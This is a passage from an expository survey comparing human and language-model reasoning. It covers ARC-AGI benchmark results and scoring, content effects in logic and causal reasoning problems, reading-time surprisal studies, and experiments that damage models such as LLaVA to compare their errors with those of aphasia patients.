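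Claude's rule for a stack of overlapping shapes is harder to defend. To find the bottom shape, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding rectangle. This worked on the examples because the shapes on top covered some of the bottom shape's cells. It would fail if the top shape were a thin ring, which fills little of its rectangle even when nothing covers it.

### Telling a shortcut from a legitimate alternative

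Renumbering the colours is a useful test. In the made-up puzzle, suppose red becomes 5 and grey becomes 2. The examples contain neither colour, so they stay the same, and the test row is still red, grey, orange. But its numbers are now 5 2 7, and the second smallest is 5, which is red. Claude's rule therefore gives two different answers for the same picture. The answer depends on the notation, which is a fault whether or not one favours human concepts. Gemini's rule about the edge of the grid would pass this test.

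Beger and colleagues tried something close to this with a newer model, GPT-5.2, replacing every digit with a symbol such as "!" or "&". Averaged over two runs, its accuracy fell from 79 to 65 percent on the original ARC and from 23 to 15 percent on the harder second version. They conclude that the model had come to rely too heavily on the usual digits. But it still solved most of the original ARC puzzles, so a good deal of its ability evidently didn't depend on them. The symbols may also have been harder to read, which was a concern with shuffled alphabets too. Shuffling the digits among the colours would avoid this problem because the model would still get ordinary numbers.

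Renumbering can't expose the rule about overlapping shapes, because that rule doesn't use the numbers. Beger and colleagues didn't try it, but a researcher could add an example that contradicts the model's rule, such as the stack with a ring on top, and ask again. If the model switches to "the shape at the bottom", it had the concept available and made a reasonable choice between two rules. If it keeps its old rule and adds an exception for rings, it probably lacks the concept.

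### From 3 to 96 percent

Progress on ARC was slow for years. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5 percent. Then, in December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 87.5 percent on a similar set. Mitchell puts the cost at nearly $5,000 per puzzle. Beger and colleagues cite an average of 64 percent for people on a somewhat easier set.

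The foundation released a second version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules or steps and take people about five minutes each, compared with about 30 seconds for the old ones. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3 percent. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The foundation's frequent claim that people can solve every puzzle is true only of people as a group. A single test-taker scores 60 percent on average, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks.

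Practice accounts for some of the improvement. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's colours for numbers in its chain of thought, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The model must have seen a lot of ARC material in training. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes how a developer could have a model write and solve millions of similar puzzles and then train on the solutions. Even a small model can do well with specialised training. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

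### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and made the private games unlike the public ones so that practice on the public ones would help less.

The foundation kept a game only if at least two out of ten members of the public completed it on their first encounter. This is what it means by saying that people can solve 100 percent of the games. The scores for AI measure something else. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

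score = (*h*/*a*)²

up to a cap, and later levels count for more. A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. That was a very poor result, but the contrast between "100 percent" and "under 1 percent" exaggerates the gap because the two figures aren't on the same scale.

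The scores of OpenAI's models, in percent, improved as follows. The May scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November scores from Faisal.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
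| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The two setups differ in what a model can remember. In the standard one, as The Decoder explained in July, the model loses its reasoning after each action. It keeps only what it writes in its visible notes. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from this change alone. For GPT-6 Astra, the setup mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Its scores in the adapted setup never fell below 96.7 percent, even with the reasoning setting at "none".

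Whether memory is an auxiliary factor depends on what the games are supposed to test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's January report, listed memory among the abilities that the new games would require. The list that came with the games in March has exploration, modelling, setting goals and planning, but not memory. The foundation defends the standard setup because it treats every company's models alike, and it thinks a truly general system should manage under those conditions. But the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, even though they had no scratch pad.

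The foundation found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 on one game by itself and 97.1 percent with software whose designers had studied some of the public games. On another game, it scored 0 with or without the software. So the model could perceive the first game and act in it, but people had supplied much of the strategy.

GPT-6 Astra's notes also give some idea of the rules a newer model works with. In one game it recorded the player's position and noted that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. In another it planned which mechanical parts to lengthen and which to shorten, though it labelled them by colour number. These notes mix object concepts with grid notation, much as the rules in ConceptARC did. They are better evidence of method than those rules, because in the standard setup the model has only its notes to rely on from one move to the next. But ARC Prize picked the examples,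 and nobody has sorted such notes systematically, the way Beger and colleagues sorted the rules.

### A gap is a poor forecast

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it expected AI to still need more actions than people, even on games the AI completed. About six months later, GPT-6 Astra in the adapted setup used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize reported that its hypothesis had been wrong.

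The designers had good reasons for their expectation, since people were far ahead and the games tested something that earlier models did badly. But the foundation builds each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so a wide gap at launch is partly a result of how it chooses the tasks. The gap is real, but it shows only what the models available at launch can't do. It doesn't show whether the cause is something basic about transformers or something that the next round of training, or a change in what the model can remember, will remove.

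Publishing the gap between human and model scores may also help to close it. AI companies now routinely quote ARC scores when they announce a model, which gives them a reason to work on whatever the latest version measures. The original ARC was out for five years before o3 did well on it. On the second version, the best scores rose from 3 percent in May 2025 to 89.2 percent in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. In both cases, the size of the gap was a very poor guide to how long it would last.

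A gap is more useful for judging current models. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Its skill with still grids evidently didn't extend to games, at least in ARC Prize's setup. That fits Mitchell's warning against inferring a general ability from a high score. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 and 100 percent on the same two tests, so not all language models have this weakness.

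ARC Prize doesn't regard the results as proof of human-level general intelligence, since the games are small, closed worlds with fixed rules and goals. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If the designers again choose tasks that current models can't do, the first scores will be low, but that alone won't be a reason to expect later scores to be low.

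## Everyday reasoning: people and models making the same mistakes

On grid puzzles, people and models often reached the same right answer using different rules. In simple logic and in everyday reasoning about cause and effect, they often make the same mistakes, which can look like evidence that they reason in the same way.

### Cards, drinkers and professors

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Which cards must one turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

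The answer is D and 7. Only a card with a D and some number other than 3 can break the rule, and the 7 might have a D on its back. The 3 can't break the rule, whatever letter is on its back. Most people choose D, but they are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. In one study, even academic mathematicians chose correctly less than half the time.

Now suppose the cards stand for people in a bar and read "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Many more people now choose the right cards, "beer" and "16". Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that accuracy changes with what a problem is about even though its logical form stays the same. Some object that the two problems don't have quite the same form, because finding out who is breaking a rule differs from finding out whether a rule is true.

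That objection doesn't apply to belief bias, a content effect in syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For example, "All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors" is invalid, because the professors who read need not be students. Replacing "are professors" with "write essays" leaves the argument invalid, but people are much more likely to accept it because the conclusion is true. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 percent of the time.

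*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) compared people with models such as Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 on new versions of both problems. People and models judged syllogisms more accurately when logic and belief agreed, and tended to do better on the card task when the rule was realistic.

People and models made less similar mistakes on the card task, where both had to pick exactly two cards. People tended to pick the two that the rule mentions, like D and 3, while models more often included a card like F, which can't break the rule. But part of this difference depended on the scoring. When the researchers left out a correction for how probable each answer was to begin with, the models' errors looked more human in some cases.

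Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the shared effects. Models may have learned the mistakes from text that people wrote. Or they may have developed the same habit independently, because most text describes believable situations, so relying on belief usually helps to predict it. People would have a similar reason to rely on belief, since most situations they meet are believable.

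### Soup, stoves and Chicago

Few people need to solve syllogisms in daily life, so Studdiford and Lupyan tested everyday cause and effect. They wrote 433 short problems, each with two possible answers. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder? The correct answer is colder, but people often got this wrong, even though they knew that soup on the stove gets warmer. They did much better when they were told that the soup got colder and asked where it had been.

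In another problem, Chicago is north of Ali, who then turns around. Chicago is still north of Ali. People made more mistakes when the problem used something nearby, such as a painting. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that people picture Chicago in an outdoor scene, where compass directions are fixed, but picture a painting in a room, where they rarely think in compass directions.

The 142 participants got 71 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers also tested 46 models. For the 42 with public weights, they measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer to the wrong one. The table compares people with Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched them best, on eight of the eleven kinds of problem. A negative number means Gemma preferred the wrong answer on average.

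| Kind of problem | People, percent correct | Gemma's preference for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92 | 15.7 |
| An action moves an object | 88 | 12.0 |
| An action leaves an object's state as it was | 79 | 2.7 |
| Distant place: in front, behind, left or right | 75 | 4.5 |
| An action leaves an object where it was | 70 | −1.0 |
| Nearby object: in front, behind, left or right | 67 | 1.3 |
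| Distant place: compass direction | 64 | −2.5 |
| Nearby object: compass direction | 58 | −7.3 |

Each kind of problem came in two forms, one about the outcome and one about the cause. Across the resulting 22 averages, the correlation between people and Gemma was 0.89, so the same kinds of problem tended to be hard for both. This doesn't mean they did equally well, as Gemma got only 61 percent right. Within each kind, people's and Gemma's results on individual problems matched only moderately.

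To check whether the mistakes came from carelessness, the researchers tested a second group and, later in the session, repeated the problems each person had got wrong. People who had missed a problem once had almost four times the odds of missing it again, and some defended their wrong answers in writing. Carelessness would not produce such consistent mistakes.

More seriously, some of these answers may not be mistakes. Listeners normally assume that a speaker mentions a stove for a reason. Someone who answers "warmer" may have assumed that Ali was about to heat the soup, which is a sensible way to understand a very short story. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked for the more likely answer. Their list of examples also wrongly marks "west" as correct for a box that is east of Ali when Ali turns around. If the scoring repeats this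 error, the figures for nearby objects are too low.

In a follow-up, only the object changed. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 percent of people answered that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1 percent said the same of stew. Gemma's answers depended even more on such details, and its accuracy across these problems correlated with people's at 0.40.

### Switching off parts of a model

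Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause inside the models. They studied attention heads, though they sometimes write of "neurons". Each head carries out one of the parallel comparisons between tokens in a layer.

In the sentence "The painting is north of Ali", changing "painting" to "mountain" alters the content but not the right answer, whereas changing "north" to "south" alters the answer too. The researchers ran a model on a changed sentence and recorded the output of one head. They then ran the model on the original sentence, replacing the head's own output with the recorded one, and measured how far the model's preference moved. They counted the head as content-sensitive if changes of content moved the preference more than changes of structure did, and as structure-sensitive if the reverse was true. They used three changes of each sort for every problem.

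The models contained both content-sensitive and structure-sensitive heads. The content-sensitive heads were better at predicting which problems people would get right. Switching off a few of them in Gemma sharply reduced its match with people, while switching off structure-sensitive heads reduced the match less than switching off heads at random. The pattern also held on average across 15 models.

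Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because they match patterns, as people largely do in everyday reasoning. They argue that pattern matching suits everyday life because the details of a situation usually matter. They don't deny that both people and models can represent abstract structure. A person who gets the painting wrong can step back and notice the mistake.

For people, this conclusion is still an inference from errors to mechanisms, since no one switched off parts of their brains. Using a correlation to measure the match is also a problem, because a correlation depends on what makes some problems harder than others. An abstract ability that helped people equally with every problem would not affect the correlation, and removing its counterpart from a model need not weaken the match. Studdiford and Lupyan have a partial answer. Switching off content-sensitive heads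 also did more harm to the models' preference for right answers, so these heads contribute to the models' success as well as to their human-like mistakes.

Research on syllogisms suggests that abstract structure plays a larger role. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that models learn reasoning mechanisms that don't depend on content, but that these are entangled with knowledge about the world. That fits the evidence that GPT-OSS keeps track of who did what regardless of which nouns fill the roles. Content can therefore interfere with a model's reasoning even when the model has learned a general method.

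### The same mechanism or the same level of skill?

In 2023, critics were already objecting to the inference that models think like people because they make the same errors. They argued that a system can predict something without working like it. For instance, a programmer can predict what a Python program will print without carrying out the computer's machine instructions. Likewise, a model could predict human writing, including its mistakes, by a method unlike human thought. On this view, a model's errors probably look human because it has reached about the same level of skill as people and the task makes certain mistakes easy.

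GPT-J's addition is a good example. Its sums were often ten too low, as happens when a person forgets to carry, but the cause was different. The objection also partly applies to the soup and stove problems. Each problem has only one wrong answer, so any two systems that get it wrong will give the same answer. And if some problems take more steps, any system that occasionally makes mistakes will get those wrong more often.

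But a similar level of skill can't explain the effect of changing a single word. The problems about coffee and stew take the same steps, and knowing how good someone is at such problems doesn't tell us which word will mislead them. To the extent that people and Gemma are misled by the same words, they must share something more specific, such as a strong association between stew and stoves. Models could easily pick up such associations from human writing, and the associations could then cause errors in two quite different procedures.

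One participant in the 2023 debate thought models do the same sort of thing as people making snap judgements, and proposed a test. Researchers would find a process that produces a partly predictable sequence, train both a person and a transformer to predict it, and compare their mistakes. If the transformer had trained on nothing else, it could not have copied human errors or picked up human associations. Any similarity between their mistakes would then have to come from the task or from how the two learn.

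Errors can rule out a procedure, as with the misplaced dictionary page, even if they can't always identify the one used. The critic was therefore too pessimistic in doubting that any comparison of errors would be convincing without examining the mechanisms.

Shared errors undermine a popular argument against models, which is that sensitivity to irrelevant content proves a model isn't reasoning. People are sensitive to irrelevant content too, so the same argument would prove that they aren't reasoning either. A model that makes the same errors as people can also help predict which questions people will find hard, if someone has checked it against people on similar questions. Both points hold even if the model doesn't work the way people do.

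### Better models make fewer human mistakes

In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent of the problems right and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 87 percent. Both did much better than people but matched people's pattern of answers less closely than Gemma did.

Belief bias shows a similar trend. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested models on syllogisms where logic and belief agree and on syllogisms where they conflict. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

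| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 |

Asking a model to reason in writing does not always remove the bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that written reasoning often justified the same biased answer, for example by rejecting an argument's logic because birds aren't cows. Still, the models at the bottom of the table have almost no bias left, so a conclusion about how people and Gemma reason may not apply to stronger models.

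Similarity declines partly because a model that gets nearly everything right has few errors left to compare with people's. Studdiford and Lupyan also had only right or wrong answers from the closed models, not the finer preferences they measured in Gemma. DeepSeek-R1 tended to write more reasoning on the problems that people got wrong, so it evidently still shared some of their difficulties. Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't inspect GPT-5.2, but they suspect that further training has taught the better models to pick out the patterns that suit the task. They don't assume that these models reason more abstractly.

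The remaining errors can even become more like people's. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, gave 38 models 383 problems for which a theory of human reasoning predicts a particular fallacy. The theory holds that people treat new information as the answer to a question and too quickly drop the possibilities that don't match it. Suppose either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. We then learn that Sally has a king. In an earlier experiment, 60 percent of people concluded that Mary has an ace. That doesn't follow, because Sally could have a king even if the second possibility is true.

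Models with higher ratings from users did not get more of these problems right, but a larger share of their wrong answers were the fallacies predicted by a theory of human reasoning. The correlation was a modest 0.36, and the researchers compared the models with the theory's predictions, not with people who had tried the same problems. One plausible explanation is that weak models go wrong for many reasons, such as misreading a premise, and as those errors disappear, the remaining errors are those caused by traps in the problem itself. A model's errors can therefore become rarer on one test and more like people's on another.

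Errors on grid puzzles also suggest that the task explains some of the resemblance. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of wrong answers that people and reasoning models gave to puzzles from the original ARC. For each error, they had a language model make small changes to a program that solves the puzzle, and for about half of the errors this produced a program that gave exactly the same wrong answer. Both people and models tended to use rules that were too simple, or that fitted only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the right rule was to pick the least common object, but picking the rightmost one also worked for the first two examples and failed only on the third.

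LeGris and colleagues suggest that people and models both settle for a rule that is good enough. That is a real similarity, but almost any solver that stops before checking every example would make such mistakes, however it found its rule. The programs also describe only the rule a solver ended up with, not how the solver found it.

### Reading a misleading sentence

Reading allows a finer comparison than right and wrong answers, because it gives a measurement for every word. People read predictable words faster, and a language model gives a probability for each word. Researchers convert that probability into a quantity called surprisal, measured in bits:

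surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If reading were hard only because words are hard to predict, surprisal should account for the extra time people spend on difficult sentences.

Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, tracked the eyes of 368 people as they read sentences like "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion". Most readers first assume that the hiker found a dog, then have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "was". Adding "that" after "found" prevents the misreading. The researchers used 409 sets of surprisal values from transformers and other language models. They estimated from ordinary sentences how much each bit of surprisal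 slows readers, then used those estimates to predict the delay in the misleading sentences.

When people's eyes moved on from the critical word, they had spent 17 milliseconds longer on it than in the clear version, averaged over three types of misleading sentence. GPT-2's surprisal predicted a similar delay of 12 milliseconds. But people also looked back from that word 92 percent more often, while the largest increase predicted by any model was 8 percent. When they looked back from the following word, they took an extra 584 milliseconds before moving on, while the largest prediction was 29. To explain even the low end of that delay, surprisal would have to be about 34 bits higher in the misleading version, which means the word would have to be about 17 billion times less likely.

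Timkey and colleagues conclude that prediction explains routine reading but not the extra effort of noticing and repairing a misunderstanding. This is evidence against the idea that people understand sentences only by predicting the next word. It doesn't show that models fail to understand the sentences that mislead people, since a model that was never misled would have nothing to repair.

Larger models with more training predicted even smaller delays, so they matched people less well. Oh and Linzen's *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* describes the same reversal for ordinary texts. In early studies, models that predicted words better also predicted reading times better, but from about 2022, studies of stronger models found the opposite.

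Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch between models and people to the models' superior memory. Many readers don't know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, so the town's name is less predictable to them than to a model trained on far more text than they have read. A transformer can also use a word that appeared thousands of words earlier, which a person may have forgotten. Oh and Linzen cite experiments in which models matched people better after researchers limited the models' access to earlier words.

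Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Reading Time Best*, propose instead that reading time depends on simple statistics about which short sequences of words are common, and that strong models have learned more complicated ones. The models closest to those simple statistics also predicted reading times best. Under either explanation, limiting a model to recent words should improve its match with people, so those memory experiments can't show which is correct.

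The mismatch matters when developers have one AI system play a user to test another system's instructions. The US National Science Foundation's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* gives the example of someone putting up a shelf with instructions that don't make clear whether to drill before or after finding the wall stud. A simulated user could easily follow instructions that would confuse a person, and the developers wouldn't learn that the instructions needed rewriting.

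## Damaged models and stroke patients

The mistakes compared so far came from healthy people and undamaged models. Neuropsychologists also study the mind by looking at which abilities people lose after a brain injury, and in 2026 researchers applied this method to language models by deliberately damaging them.

### What damage can show

After a brain injury, some people can read familiar words aloud but not invented ones such as "blick". Others can sound out invented words but have trouble with familiar ones that have irregular spellings, such as "yacht". If invented words are simply harder to read, any damage might affect them first. That would explain the first kind of patient but not the second, who loses the easier ability and keeps the harder one. Psychologists call this pair of patterns a double dissociation, and infer from it that the two abilities depend on partly different parts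 of the brain.

Aphasia is the loss of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and poor grammar but understand others fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) calls this contrast strong evidence that the brain handles grammar and meaning separately. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) caution that these labels can hide large differences between patients.

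Researchers dispute whether crossed deficits are evidence of separate modules, even in brains. Suppose two abilities both use parts P and Q, but the first relies mostly on P and the second mostly on Q. Damage to P will hurt the first ability more, and damage to Q will hurt the second more, even though neither part serves only one ability. In 1993 David Plaut and Tim Shallice damaged a small neural network that had no separate modules and found crossed deficits of this kind. Stroke damage follows blood vessels, so it often affects neighbouring areas together, and it can cut the fibres between two healthy areas. Survivors also relearn, so a test months later measures a reorganised brain.

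Researchers can damage exactly the part of a network they choose, restore it and then damage another, as they did with the small network that adds angles.

### Misnaming a butterfly

Three of the 2026 studies came from one research group at the University of South Carolina. All three used the Philadelphia Naming Test, in which a person names 175 pictures. Clinicians sort the wrong answers by how they relate to the right one. The types of wrong answer for a picture of a butterfly are as follows.

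| Type of error | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | A real word with a related meaning | "moth" |
| Formal | A real word that sounds similar | "buttercup" |
| Mixed | A real word related in both ways | "dragonfly" |
| Unrelated | A real word related in neither way | "table" |
| Nonword | An invented word that sounds similar | "flitterfly" |
| Neologism | An invented word that doesn't | "dosk" |
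| No response | Silence, a description or giving up | "I don't know" |

The model was LLaVA 1.6, which has 13 billion connection strengths and takes in images as well as text. The researchers left its vision system intact and damaged one of the 40 layers of its language model at a time. Within that layer they picked a share of the units at random and changed each connection strength *w* attached to them:

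new *w* = *w* × (1 + ε)

Here ε is a random number from a bell curve centred on 0. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.7 if ε is 0.4, and −0.2 if ε is −1.4. A wider curve changes the strengths more on average, so the damage is more severe.

### Fitting a model to a patient

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, damaged LLaVA using 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and noise level, each with 50 random draws. They tested only the 158 pictures that the model had named correctly before the damage. Every type of error appeared. Damaged versions answered "corn" for peas, "Ideas" for a tractor and "Pencil" for a pen.

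The researchers then looked for a damaged version of LLaVA to fit each of 278 patients. They grouped nonwords with neologisms, which left seven categories, including correct answers. A category counted as matched if the patient's and the model's totals differed by no more than a person's score typically varies between tests. For 97.8 percent of the patients, some version matched at least six categories, and for 79.5 percent, some version matched all seven.

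Each of these figures is the best of 200,000 attempts, which makes them less impressive. When Yang and colleagues kept each patient's best combination but took the median of its 50 random draws, the share of patients with at least six matches fell to 55.8 percent. Five combinations picked at random matched 35 percent of the patients. The margins were also wide. For invented words, the margin was about 23 answers and the average patient produced 14, so a model that produced none could match that patient in this category.

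Formal errors were the main exception. They made up at most 8.4 percent of LLaVA's answers at its most susceptible layer, but 38 percent of answers from patients who made mostly formal errors. Only six patients had no version of the model that matched them in at least six categories, and four of those six made mostly formal errors.

### From errors to places in the brain

Earlier in the year, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, asked whether a damaged model's errors could point to damage in a human brain. Using the brain scans and naming errors of 214 patients, they built formulas that estimate damage to 24 brain regions from a person's mix of errors. They then put LLaVA's errors into the formulas. To check the resulting map of damage, they compared it with the actual damage in the five patients whose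 errors were most like LLaVA's and in five patients picked at random.

In the naming task, the similar patients gave the better match for 67.1 percent of 1,987 damaged versions. In a sentence completion task, which used 184 patients, they gave the better match for 68.3 percent of 2,228 versions. Chance would give about 50 percent. The average improvement in the correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

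Much of this success may come from the human data. If patients with similar errors tend to have similar brain damage, formulas built on those patients should point towards the right damage for any realistic mix of errors, including one typed in by hand. Fridriksson and colleagues, two of whom have ownership interests in companies with patents on the method, raise a similar doubt about their finding that LLaVA's semantic and sound-based errors pointed to different brain pathways. The formulas may have carried that division over from the patients.

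Their observation about missing answers is more useful for comparing mechanisms. A patient who says nothing is often trying to answer but can't find the word or its sounds. LLaVA mostly failed to answer when the damage was extreme, and the layers involved didn't fit the pattern that Fridriksson and colleagues expected from human brain damage. They suggest that the whole process of generating text may have broken down. Both failures count as the same error but probably have different causes, much as GPT-J's sums could be ten too low for reasons other than a forgotten carry.

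### The same pictures or just the same totals?

A damaged model could make as many errors of each type as patients do, but on different pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, therefore compared LLaVA picture by picture with 88 patients, who had taken the test in 1,007 sessions altogether. For each type of answer, the researchers ranked the 175 pictures by how often patients gave that type of answer and by how often damaged versions of LLaVA did, then correlated the two rankings.

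| Type of answer | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 |
| Unrelated | 0.44 |
| No response | 0.42 |
| Mixed | 0.41 |
| Nonword | 0.35 |
| Semantic | 0.32 |
| Formal | 0.11 |
| Neologism | 0.08 |

The last two correlations are too small to distinguish from zero. The others are moderate, and may arise partly because some objects are harder for almost anyone to name. For example, patients named the stethoscope correctly 16 percent of the time and LLaVA 24 percent. Some large differences had nothing to do with language. LLaVA almost never named the iron, apparently because it didn't recognise it, while patients named it about half the time.

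When patients and LLaVA both found a picture difficult, they often failed in different ways. Patients' most common error for the stethoscope was a nonword, and LLaVA's was a semantic error. For the microscope, patients again produced mostly nonwords, while LLaVA mostly gave no response. Yang and colleagues report that patients and LLaVA did not share a most frequent error type on any picture, but this excludes failures to respond, which were the most frequent error type for both on 117 of the 175 pictures.

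They also report that LLaVA could match mildly affected patients but not severely affected ones, whose errors mostly involve sound. Their own figures don't support this. The correlation between match quality and a patient's score on a standard aphasia test is −0.75, and high scores mean mild aphasia, so taken literally, the mild cases matched worse. In the group's earlier work with 278 patients, LLaVA matched some severe cases well, because those patients mostly invented words or gave no response. The kind of error a patient makes seems to affect the match more than the severity of the aphasia.

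### The missing stage

A standard theory of speaking, developed by the psychologist Gary Dell and others, divides naming into two stages. To name a cat, a speaker first picks the word "cat" over words with related meanings, such as "dog" and "rat", and then assembles its sounds. A fault in the first stage can produce "dog", while a fault in the second can produce "mat" or a nonword such as "gat".

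LLaVA picks its answer from about 32,000 tokens. If "cat" is a single token, LLaVA produces it whole, so it has no step at which an *m* could replace the *c*. Damage can shift probability from "cat" to "dog", because the two words occur in similar contexts, but "mat" is no closer to "cat" than many other words are. Yang and colleagues therefore correctly predicted that LLaVA and the patients would make semantic, mixed and unrelated errors on the same pictures, but not formal errors or neologisms.

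One of LLaVA's formal errors illustrates the difference. When shown a pear, a damaged version of the model answered "Pair". A person who said this aloud would be right, since the two words sound the same, but LLaVA produces only text, so its answer is an error.

The effect of word length also fits the explanation. Patients produced more nonwords for longer names, as one would expect if each additional sound is another chance to make an error, but LLaVA showed no such trend.

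The evidence is weaker elsewhere. The researchers already knew that LLaVA produced too few formal errors, so the prediction about them wasn't entirely blind, although nobody had tested it picture by picture. They made no firm prediction for nonwords, which Dell's theory assigns to the second stage. When nonwords did match, they concluded that a picture's difficulty at the first stage determines where nonwords occur. When they damaged only layer 19, the correlation for formal errors rose to 0.27, not far below the overall figure for semantic errors.

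LLaVA may still have some information about sound. Nobody designed GPT-OSS to keep track of subjects and objects, yet it learned to, so a network without a designed stage may still have learned something similar. In their earlier study, Yang and colleagues rescored about 37 million answers and found that 7.6 percent were nonwords that sounded somewhat like the right word, while 1.3 percent were genuine formal errors. Most of the resemblances were slight, and English spelling could account for many of them. The researchers conclude that LLaVA has some sound structure but can't look up real words by their sound. Adding a component trained on speech would be a better test. If the missing stage is the cause, LLaVA should then start to make formal errors on the same pictures as patients do.

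### Does the kind of damage matter?

Random noise is only one way to damage a network, and it may not resemble a stroke. In an early comparison with 81 patients, Yang and colleagues matched at least six categories for 81 percent of the patients when they added noise, but for only 54 percent when they set connection strengths to zero.

Roll and colleagues, a separate team at Stanford, used the second method on five text-only models with about a billion connection strengths each. They set to zero between a quarter and all of the strengths in one component of one layer, and collected 112,426 answers to tasks such as describing a scene. One damaged model wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score both these answers and 6,000 speech samples from people with and without aphasia for the same list of symptoms.

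All the symptoms turned up in the models, including ones that involve sound, but in very different proportions. The meaning was unclear in 45.2 percent of the human samples and 14.4 percent of the models' answers, while repetition loops appeared in 10.9 percent of the human samples and 43.4 percent of the models' answers. In a smaller set that experts had scored, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical type of aphasia, and none of 255 model samples did. Roll and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the strengths with their average instead of zero, so the choice of zero doesn't explain the difference. But the models and tasks also differed from those in South Carolina, and these models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops.

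The most serious evidence comes from the picture-by-picture study itself. Yang and colleagues ran four smaller models with different software, and only one or two of the eight types of answer matched the patients', compared with six for LLaVA. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the original LLaVA did just as badly when they ran it with the new software. Like most of the smaller models, it now gave mainly unrelated words. The smaller models still rarely made formal errors, but they also rarely made semantic errors, which they should make if the two-stage explanation is right.

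The South Carolina studies even conflict on which layers matter most. Fridriksson and colleagues found that LLaVA withstood damage to its early layers better than damage to its later ones, whereas Yang and colleagues found that it answered 20 percent correctly after damage to its first layer and 72 percent after damage to its last. So the pattern in which six types of answer match and two don't may result partly from damaging one model in one way.

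### How far the missing stage reaches

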